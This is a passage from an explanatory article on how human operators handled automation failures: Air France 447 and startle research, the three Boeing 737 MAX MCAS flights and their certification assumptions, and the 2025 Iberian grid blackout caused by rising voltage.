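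Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. They put 26 professional pilots, each flying alone, through eight short flights in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Two flights were uneventful. The others included an engine failure, cargo breaking loose, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. The pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds, starting 5 to 15 seconds before each event and continuing for 28 seconds after it, and had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The slowdown in their responses after an event indicated how much of their attention it had taken. After each flight, they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

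Each extra point on the startle rating was associated with a reaction 49 milliseconds slower, after adjusting for differences between pilots and between flights. By this estimate, going from the lowest rating to the highest would slow a reaction by about 0.2 seconds. Surprise had no significant separate effect, and neither rating predicted how many answers were right. The engine failure, which the pilots had to counter by hand, slowed their reactions by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off and reduced their accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Having to fly the aircraft seems to have taken more attention than being startled did.

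The false stall warning is the event closest to flight 447. It required no action, yet it disrupted pilots for all 28 seconds measured, much like the failures that needed manual control. The continuing noise may explain this. The lightning strike also startled pilots, but its effect soon passed. Pilots with more flying hours tended to slow down less, with a correlation of about −0.6.

Chen and colleagues point out that people in a simulator know they are safe, so real emergencies probably startle pilots more. Their pilots also had no colleague to help or distract them, and the ratings relied on memory. But a delay of a fraction of a second cannot explain why a pilot would raise the nose for most of a minute. Startle is a good explanation for the first jerk of the stick, but what followed looks more like a failure to make sense of the situation. The number task may not have captured that kind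 of failure, because the surprising events in the simulator were fairly easy to work out.

### Pilot error or a badly designed handover

BEA's simulation supports blaming the pilots. Without any inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft would have rolled slowly but kept roughly the same altitude and pitch. This is strong evidence that his intervention made things worse, though the simulation covers less than a minute. The automation had left the engines at 84 per cent of their maximum fan speed, and level flight needed about 95, so someone would eventually have had to add thrust. The published procedure for unreliable airspeed required little more than that. The crew were supposed to switch off the automatic systems, set a known pitch and thrust, and wait.

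Other crews had coped with losing reliable airspeed in cruise. BEA examined 13 such cases on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Apart from deliberate descents, those aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, and every crew got the autopilot back. Their airspeed readings were wrong for up to three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on flight 447.

But BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four had not recognised that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases, and nearly all the crews who heard it thought it surprising and irrelevant. If trained crews repeatedly fail to do what a safety plan expects of them, the plan is wrong, and replacing the crews will not fix it. BEA left out events with too little data, so the 13 cases show that the problem was common, but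 not how often it came close to disaster.

The best comparison is a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003. At least two of the A330's probes iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, one of them all the way. The nose rose by 8 degrees and the stall warning sounded. The pilots then pushed the nose down hard. They handled the aircraft roughly for four minutes, but its altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Air France's crew was therefore not alone in pulling back when startled, but the two crews responded differently to the stall warning.

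The handover made it likely that a crew would misread the situation, and this crew's sustained climb after misreading it led to the crash. Both explanations of the accident are therefore partly right, but they do not lead to equally useful remedies. The pilots were not careless. The pilot flying was following a display that showed nose-up commands. He had practised stalls only at around 10,000 feet, when he knew they were coming, and full thrust with the nose at about 12 degrees resembled the drill he had learned for a stall warning just after take-off. His colleague could not easily see what he was doing with the sidestick. Their failure to ever discuss a warning that repeated the word "stall" for 54 seconds is harder to excuse.

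If the pilot had held the aircraft roughly level, the crew would have had minutes to work out what was wrong, and the probes would have cleared in the meantime. His climb used up that time in 46 seconds. BEA calls this a weakness of the whole safety model, which assumes that a crew will first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The pilots of flight 447 needed to understand what the aircraft was doing to control it properly, but they could not understand the fault while the aircraft was out of control.

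### Changes to probes, displays and training

Engineers already knew about the problem with the probes, and Airbus and Air France were replacing the type fitted to this aircraft. The airline had modified its first A330 two days before the crash and finished the rest by 11 June. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then banned the old type from the A330 and A340 and allowed the replacement type in only one of the three positions. In December 2010 it told crews not to re-engage the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because two probes can agree and both be wrong.

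Better probes make the handover rarer but don't help pilots who still face one, so BEA also asked regulators to review the displays. It wanted a specific message when the computers detect an airspeed fault, a visual stall warning in addition to the audible one, and flight director bars that disappear or give suitable guidance in a stall. It also asked them to review the 60-knot rule and consider giving pilots a direct reading of the angle of attack. EASA's test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in a simulator and kept the failure's official severity at "major", its rating before the accident.

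Air France changed its training sooner. In the summer of 2009 it added a simulator session covering unreliable airspeed in cruise, high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. From March 2010 the captain had to name the relief pilot, who would sit on the left and monitor while the other co-pilot flew. Under that rule, the more experienced co-pilot on flight 447 would have been formally in charge only if the captain had chosen him.

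Practising a known exercise does not prepare pilots for the shock of an unknown one, and the BEA recommended including surprise in training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, a survey of research on startle and surprise in aviation, cites Landman and colleagues for the idea that varied, unexpected simulator scenarios could reduce the fear that makes startle worse. Chen and colleagues note that by 2026 both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration had added startle and surprise to their rules for training pilots to prevent and recover from upsets, in which an aircraft enters an unintended and dangerous attitude or speed.

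## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: three crews against the same faulty automation

Between October 2018 and March 2019, three crews flying the Boeing 737 MAX had to counter an automatic function that was pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading. One crew switched it off and landed. The other two crashed, killing 346 people. Unlike the automation on Air France 447, which disconnected when its data became unreliable, the function on the MAX kept operating, and a crew that did nothing would probably have crashed.

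### Why MCAS kept coming back

The automated function was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in reshaped housings, and these tended to push the nose up further at a high angle of attack. According to the 2019 US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing added MCAS to counter this tendency and later extended it to lower speeds.

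MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally set the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel. This is called trimming, and it lets the aircraft hold its attitude without any force on the control column. The column moves only the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is badly set, the pilot has to keep pulling hard on the column.

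MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and it needed a high reading from just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. It then tilted the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees over nine or ten seconds. If the reading was correct, the nose dropped, the angle of attack fell and MCAS moved the stabiliser back, but a faulty sensor's reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did.

A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, which started again five seconds later if the reading was still high, so the pilot had to reverse each movement fully. Suppose the stabiliser starts at 5 units on the cockpit scale, where one unit is a degree and 0 is the nose-down limit. If the pilot puts back only 1.5 of every 2.5 units, the stabiliser reaches that limit on the fourth activation.

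Two cut-out switches between the pilots could stop MCAS for good by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor. They also disconnected the pilots' trim switches, which left the pilots only a wheel to turn by hand.

### Lion Air 43: the crew that switched it off

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error, according to the final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

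Flight 43 to Jakarta took off with this sensor. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the rest of the flight. Messages showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a light indicated a fault in the system that gives the column its artificial resistance. The bad sensor had caused all of these warnings, but no message identified it to the crew.

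When the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it back. After this had happened several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cut-out switches, then turned the power back on, and the problem returned almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor pilot training covered MCAS, but by switching the power off and on, the captain had identified the stabiliser motor as the problem without knowing why it was running. A third pilot, travelling off duty, was in the cockpit, so this crew had more attention to spare than the two that followed.

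Their override helped. Afterwards, they told the engineers in Jakarta about the speed and altitude disagreements and the warning light, but not about the stick shaker or the cut-out switches. The aircraft also had no working alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, so nothing directed the engineers to the new one. The aircraft flew again the next morning with the same sensor.

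### Lion Air 610: five minutes of successful corrections

The pilots of flight 610 were experienced. The captain, 31, had 5,176 hours on the 737, and his co-pilot, 41, had 4,286. The voice recorder captured no pre-departure discussion of the previous flight's faults. At take-off the pilots got the same warnings as the previous crew, and MCAS activated about two minutes later.

The captain responded to the first nose-down movement by asking for some flap and trimming the nose back up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS for about two minutes, but the crew did not know they had found a second way of stopping it. They then retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

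Over the next five and a quarter minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew, mostly the captain, trimmed the nose back up. He kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, close enough to its proper setting for the aircraft to keep flying. Bainbridge described how a controller can hide a slow leak by compensating for it. The captain's corrections may have similarly hidden the problem from the first officer, because the aircraft behaved tolerably while he made them.

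The speed readings disagreed, so the captain had asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the co-pilot took more than a minute to find. While he read it out, air traffic controllers gave the crew seven new headings in about five minutes. The controllers knew of a "flight control problem" but not how serious it was. Nothing in the recorded exchanges suggests that either pilot considered the runaway stabiliser checklist, which includes using the cut-out switches.

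The captain then asked the co-pilot to take over. KNKT's timeline of the handover includes no mention of the trim. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units.

| Seconds after the co-pilot took control | Automatic nose-down trim | Co-pilot's nose-up trim | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units after his input |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two inputs | 3.4 units after his inputs |
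| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units after his input |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units before his input |

By the end, the co-pilot was pulling on the column with a force of 42 kg, but he trimmed only in short touches. The recording stopped 60 seconds after he took control. The handover between the two pilots resembled a sudden handover from automation. Before taking over, the co-pilot had been reading a checklist while his colleague dealt with the main difficulty by hand, apparently without ever describing it.

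The crew of flight 610 had more than nine minutes after MCAS first activated, so lack of time does not explain the loss, but they spent those minutes on the wrong problem. The Indonesian investigators (KNKT) blamed the many alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio traffic for the crew's difficulties, and judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. They listed nine contributing factors in all (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

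### Ethiopian 302: the right switches, with the aircraft out of trim

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive describing the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight. Neither Lion Air crew had received this guidance.

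Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The fullest account of the flight is *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau. The captain, 29, had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and the co-pilot, 25, had 361 in total. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The stick shaker started, and the captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt. It disconnected itself after 32 seconds. Four seconds later the flaps were up and MCAS activated.

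| Time since MCAS first activated | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 seconds | MCAS trims nose-down | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 seconds | Captain trims up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 seconds | MCAS activates again; captain then trims up for 9 seconds | back to 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | Crew use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 1 minute 50 seconds | Co-pilot tries to trim by hand and fails | little changed |
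| 3 minutes 11 seconds | Electric trim is working again; captain trims up in two very short inputs | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS activates for 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | Recording ends | |

Thirty-five seconds after MCAS began, the co-pilot, who had 361 flight hours, suggested using the cut-out switches. The switches kept the stabiliser from moving when the computer next commanded nose-down trim.

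But when the crew cut the electrical power, the stabiliser was still more than two units further nose-down than before MCAS started. Both pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 43 kg for two and a half minutes. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. An overspeed warning then sounded while the stick shaker was warning of a stall.

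Trimming by hand is hardest in this situation. The wheel turns a long screw that moves the stabiliser, and air loads on the stabiliser and the raised elevators resist that movement. These loads grow with the square of the speed, so they are nearly twice as high at 340 knots as at 250. The co-pilot gave up after a few seconds. Lion Air 43's crew had undone MCAS's stabiliser movements before cutting power to the trim motor, which probably made trimming by hand much easier.

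Turning the power back on went against the directive and gave MCAS control of the stabiliser again, but there was some sense in it. The captain had just said that pulling together was not enough, and the electric motor was the only other way to move the stabiliser. At the rate his earlier inputs had achieved, about 0.2 units a second, he would have needed to hold the switch for some 12 seconds to return to 4.6 units. MCAS could not have restarted until five seconds after he let go, which was long enough to cut the power again. Instead he pressed the switch twice, briefly, which allowed MCAS to restart without correcting the trim. Restoring power therefore made things worse, but it might well have saved the aircraft if he had held the switch for long enough and then cut the power again.

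Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling contributed to the crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian finding of probable cause, which attributes the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and describes its activation as "unrecoverable". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had commented on a draft, and it published those comments itself after Ethiopia left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). It agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time, and wanted their use of electric trim and engine thrust included among the causes. NTSB (2023) objected to several other findings. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that French investigators also thought the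 final report had ignored or suppressed evidence from the flight recorders.

The American criticism is fair within limits. The flight data support the point about trim and thrust, and pilots learn less from a report that omits it. But "recoverable" here means that a crew could recover if it took the right actions in the right order while contradictory warnings were going off. Whether Boeing should have relied on crews to do this is a separate question, on which the US board had been severely critical three years earlier.

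### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer must list each system's possible failures and rate how serious each would be. The rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could activate MCAS.

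The "major" rating depended on how Boeing assumed pilots would respond. Boeing expected them to readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They would take "immediate action" to trim away any heavy force on the column. If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure from memory. Boeing assumed a response time of about four seconds, one to notice the fault and three to react.

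Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. But the captain of Lion Air 610 first trimmed against MCAS 11 seconds after it activated, and the captain of Ethiopian 302 did so after 14 seconds. Before trimming, the Lion Air captain had called for flaps, and the Ethiopian captain was pulling on the column.

Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would produce, and watched how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. The NTSB criticised the tests because they did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, the failure that would trigger MCAS and also set off the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings. Boeing had measured how pilots respond to one clear symptom, but in a real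 failure that symptom would be harder to pick out among several others, most of which pointed to a problem with the airspeed.

The omission matters because those warnings lead pilots to a different checklist. Lion Air 610's crew followed the airspeed warnings and never got to the stabiliser checklist. Startle may partly explain a slow first reaction, but not several minutes spent on another problem. The NTSB compared the warnings to the failure messages on Air France 447.

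### Is a pilot who can override enough?

The "major" rating rests on an argument that designers of other automated systems also use: the automation may sometimes act wrongly, but a trained person can override it, so designers need not make the automation itself withstand the fault. The conclusion follows only if several premises are all true.

| Premise | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
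|---|---|---|---|
| The pilots have a control that stops the system | True | True | True |
| They recognise the fault and choose that control in time | True, after several activations | **False** | True, after 38 seconds |
| The system stays stopped | False for the trim switches, true for the cut-out switches | **False:** they used only the trim switches | True until the crew restored power |
| They can fly the aircraft once they have stopped the system | True | Not tested | **False:** they could not trim by hand |

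Certification had concentrated on whether the pilots could stop the system, and they always could. But the most natural override, the trim switch under the pilot's thumb, stopped it for only five seconds at a time. Cutting the power stopped it until the power was restored, but also removed the electric trim that the crew needed to undo the system's earlier trim changes. A crew therefore had to trim fully before cutting the power, and the less they had trimmed, the more tempting it became to switch the power back on.

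A safety case has to assume that nearly every crew will control the fault. Defenders of the argument can point to Lion Air 43, whose crew coped without having heard of MCAS, and to the American view that Ethiopian 302 was recoverable, but these suggest only that a good crew could succeed. If crews failed to control this fault once in 100 times, the chance of losing at least two of three flights would be about 1 in 3,400. Three flights are a tiny sample, and the two Lion Air flights involved the same aircraft, but they still make such a low failure rate hard to believe.

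### The redesign, and what regulators count on now

In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing described three changes to the software. MCAS now turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and a pilot can always overpower it with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training. The third software change matters most for the argument about overrides, because when the plane's nose drops, a pilot will pull back on the column without needing to diagnose the cause, and that is now enough to counter MCAS.

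Even with the new software, one bad sensor can still set off many misleading warnings. Most of the seven recommendations the NTSB made to the FAA in 2019 concern this problem. The NTSB wanted manufacturers of all airliners, not only the MAX, to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond promptly and correctly. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

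Some of this is now reaching the MAX fleet. The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), the approval triggers new safety requirements for the other models. Congress had tied these upgrades to the approval in 2022. They include a third, calculated value for the angle of attack, which the computers can use to check the two sensors, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall or overspeed warning. The upgrade deadlines apply to US-registered aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

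Regulators still rely on pilots, as they have to. Two weeks before the certification, the FAA cleared a navigation software problem on the MAX 10 because pilots remain in control when it occurs, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*. That reasoning may well be sound for a navigation fault, which usually leaves a crew more time than a moving stabiliser does, but it still depends on the pilots noticing that the aircraft is off course.

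## The Iberian blackout, 2025: grid operators' corrections raise the voltage

The electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In the half hour before the collapse, control room operators had been following an agreed procedure to counter swings in the grid's power and voltage. The swings died down, but the measures also raised the voltage. About ten minutes later, the voltage began to climb out of control, and power stations across Spain disconnected from the grid.

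ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published a factual report in October 2025 and its conclusions in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the findings. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which did not lose power, led the panel, but one member came from Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid. The panel had no authority to assign liability. It found several interacting causes and described the blackout as Europe's first from excessive voltage.

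### Why a lightly loaded line raises the voltage

In an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between the equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). By convention, capacitors supply it and coils absorb it. A surplus in one part of the grid raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it.

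A transmission line does both. Its wires and the ground beneath them act as a capacitor, while the magnetic field around the wires absorbs reactive power. For each of the line's three phases, the net supply is:

Q = V²B − I²X

Here V is the voltage between the wire and earth, and I is the current. B and X describe how strongly the line acts as a capacitor and as a coil. The voltage stays nearly constant, so the first term hardly changes. The second term is proportional to the square of the current, so halving the current cuts it to a quarter.

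An illustrative 400 kV line about 200 km long has B = 0.00075 siemens and X = 60 ohms. The figures below are totals for all three phases.

| Current | Reactive power supplied | Reactive power absorbed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A | 120 Mvar | 180 Mvar | absorbs 60 Mvar |
| 500 A | 120 Mvar | 45 Mvar | supplies 75 Mvar |

Halving the current turns the line from a net absorber of reactive power into a net source. Connecting an identical line in parallel has a similar effect. If the 1,000 A divides equally, the two lines together supply 150 Mvar, whereas the single line absorbed 60. A rise in voltage also causes a further rise, because at 420 kV each line would generate 132 Mvar instead of 120.

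Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. A reactor is either on or off, and in Spain operators switched them by hand. Generators in conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously and automatically. In the lecture *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), an engineer at Imperial College London, points out that only ten such plants were doing this on the day of the blackout, few of them in the south.

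Spanish rules had most wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant at the upper end of the usual range absorbed about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it generated. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid lost about 100 Mvar of absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

### Two oscillations and the measures against them

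At 12:03 the power flowing through the Iberian grid began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds, and this lasted nearly five minutes. The voltage swung too, by up to 30 kV in the worst places, and its average fell. The panel traced this oscillation to the electronic controls of generators in southern Spain. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) points to a single solar plant in Badajoz province, near the Portuguese border. A slower oscillation, with one swing about every five seconds, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. Engineers already knew this pattern, in which the Iberian grid swings against the far side of the European grid.

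Oscillations between regions tend to die away faster when the regions are more strongly connected and less power flows between them. The Spanish and French grid companies had developed a common protocol based on this after an incident in 2016. In 2025, the operators followed it and also corrected the low voltage that the oscillations had caused.

| Measure | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|
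| Connect more 400 kV lines, ten in all | Tie the regions together more strongly | Raises it, because each line carries less current |
| Cut exports to France by 1,300 MW and to Portugal by 545 MW | Reduce the flow between regions | Raises it, because lines carry less and solar plants absorb less |
| Hold the direct-current link at 1,000 MW towards France | Stop the link's flow from following the swings | Little direct effect |
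| Disconnect shunt reactors | Correct the low voltage during the swings | Raises it |

The export cuts raised the voltage more because of how the market chose which plants would reduce generation. The balancing system ignored plants' locations within Spain and accepted the cheapest offers. These came mainly from solar plants in the south, far from France, so the cuts reduced the power flowing through long stretches of line across the country.

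The panel credits the measures with damping both oscillations. This is convincing for the second, which was the kind the protocol was designed for. It is less certain for the first, because Red Eléctrica's own report states that the oscillation stopped when the solar plant stabilized. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, warns that a protocol for natural oscillations may not work on one that a faulty plant keeps driving. The operators may therefore have raised the voltage at 12:03 for little benefit, though they did not yet know where the swings came from. EPRI also estimated that damping was close to zero and inferred that the plan was relatively ineffective, but it measured this while the grid was swinging, so the estimate is weak evidence of the damping after the operators had acted.

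The low voltage caused by the swings ended when they did, but the operators' corrections were still in place. Voltages began to rise at 12:22. The operators started reconnecting reactors and asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help regulate the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start. At 12:32 the swings had stopped, the main 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, and about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

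The pace of manual switching may have made the grid's condition harder to judge. EPRI counted more than 100 manual actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. Software that checks whether a grid could survive the next fault typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so its latest result can be out of date when operators switch equipment this quickly. EPRI had no information on how Red Eléctrica's tools performed.

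### From the first voltage rise to the collapse

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb as large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
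| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage at the nearby grid substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. As more plants disconnected, less reactive power was absorbed and the lines from the south carried less current, so the voltage rose again and disconnected still more plants.

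Overvoltage protection tripped the Granada transformer while the voltage on its 400 kV side was still within limits. Red Eléctrica infers that the overvoltage was on the lower-voltage side. Such transformers can adjust the ratio between their two voltages in steps to keep the lower one steady, and during the swings this one had probably moved to a setting that compensated for low grid voltage. According to EPRI, there is usually a delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, so a fast rise in grid voltage could push the lower side above its limit before the transformer responded. The cause of many other trips remains unknown.

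After the voltage began to climb, the operators had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection and another 27 before the collapse. The unconnected reactors could have absorbed some of the excess, but noticing the rise, choosing which reactors to connect and switching them required more time than that. The operators had been reconnecting reactors for ten minutes before the climb began, but had no indication that they had so little time left.

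### Load shedding raised the voltage too

The grid's automatic defences also failed, although they worked as designed. They mainly protect against a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall below its normal 50 Hz. At 49.5 Hz, relays began to disconnect about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants. From 49 Hz, they disconnected industrial customers and then parts of towns and cities.

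Disconnecting demand this way helps when a shortage of generation is the only problem. In Spain the shortage came from plants disconnecting at high voltage, and shedding load raised the voltage further by unloading the lines and removing equipment that absorbed reactive power. More generators then disconnected, which lowered the frequency again. The automation, as designed, had the same side effect as the operators' protocol, since both relieved one problem by reducing the flow of power. Load shedding can also cut off rooftop solar panels on the same local circuits as the customers.

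The operators' change to the direct-current link also did some harm at this stage. They had fixed its flow, so it kept sending 1,000 MW to France while Spain was importing heavily over the alternating-current lines. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) defends the fixed setting as a proven way of damping oscillations and denies that it deprived Spain of any European support. The cascade was probably beyond recovery by the time the exports mattered.

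The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. Inertia is the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, and some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of it. The automatic separation from France did keep the collapse from spreading.

### Did the operators cause the blackout?

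In *The Iberian Blackout*, the blogger kilovar1959 accuses the operators of "tunnel vision" about the oscillations and argues that their procedures led them into a trap. The panel's findings support part of this charge. Its analysis of causes includes the lower line loading that followed the measures and the reactors that operators had disconnected and not yet reconnected.

But the measures alone did not push the grid beyond its limits. At 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe, and well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. The collapse also required failures at the power stations. Several large conventional generators had delivered the expected reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for this. Many plants had overvoltage protection that was too sensitive or acted without a delay. T&D World's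 *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power control could have prevented the cascade.

The voltage stayed within its operating range, but that range had no safety margin at its upper limit. Spain's grid could run at up to 435 kV, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same level, so a voltage just above the limit could cause a mass disconnection. Knowing that the voltage is within its limits also does not show how fast it may change. The operators had few means left to stop a sudden rise.

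The operators' actions were mostly reasonable given what they could see. The swings were large, and the procedure for them was clear. Voltage was also low at the time, so connecting lines and removing reactors seemed to help with both problems. The corrections did not feed the swings, so this was not an operator-induced oscillation like the rolling of Air France 447. The protocol was largely at fault because it specified how to damp an oscillation but did not ensure that operators had enough voltage control to absorb the side effects.

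Decisions made before that half hour are harder to defend. On 22 and 24 April the voltage in parts of the south-west had moved by about 20 kV in under two minutes. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas university in Madrid, argue that those events had already shown the limits of Spain's voltage control. On the evening of 27 April, a power station in Andalusia that was due to help control the voltage became unavailable. According to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's factual report, another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica checked the grid's security and decided that the grid didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that fewer large generators with voltage control were running that day than on any earlier day of 2025.

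EPRI also reviewed recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica's operators and a local grid company. The operators said that the south was short of voltage-controlling plants and that the market's merit order, which calls on the cheapest plants first, made it harder to get more. EPRI asks why nobody brought in hydroelectric plants, which can start quickly and help with both voltage and oscillations. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and Endesa supplied the recordings. Both companies own power stations, so they have an interest in shifting attention to the control room. But the panel confirms the missing plant in Andalusia, and *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the Spanish government's inquiry also found planning failures and too little voltage control.

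Red Eléctrica blames the generators. It maintains that it scheduled enough plants, assuming all would meet their obligations, that nothing before noon indicated what was coming, and that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous control that generators were required to provide. It also argues that no grid could be expected to survive so many failures. Engineers normally design a grid to withstand the loss of any one element, a standard known as N-1, and Red Eléctrica counts up to N-12. The count is misleading because many of these failures, which occurred within half an hour, caused one another. The chain of disconnections, each raising the voltage for the next plant, reflected a single weakness that existed before the first plant tripped.

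In April 2026 Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings over alleged breaches by Red Eléctrica and the power companies. Bialek reports that the regulator called Red Eléctrica's alleged breaches "very serious" and the companies' "serious".

### Automatic voltage control

The panel recommended that grid companies control shunt reactors automatically instead of switching them manually. France already does this with about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault made 35 such devices switch in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. Designers have to coordinate the devices, because if too many switch at once, the voltage could swing from too high to too low.

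Automatic reactors work in steps, so the panel also wanted generators to regulate voltage continuously wherever they can. For solar and wind plants, this would remove much of the side effect of the operators' export cuts, because a plant that regulates voltage absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, within the limits of its equipment, even if its output is falling. According to EPRI, most grids with a lot of wind and solar power gave up the kind of fixed-proportion rule Spain used ten to twenty years ago. Portugal already required such plants to help control the voltage, and Bialek notes that it had no voltage problems until the collapse in Spain pulled its grid down.

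Other recommendations concern the margins that operators work with:

- Spain should apply the European range of 380 to 420 kV.
- Operators should be able to see in real time how much reactive power control they have left.
- Grid companies should check the protection settings of power stations, and redesign their automatic defences to respond to fast rises in voltage as well as falling frequency.

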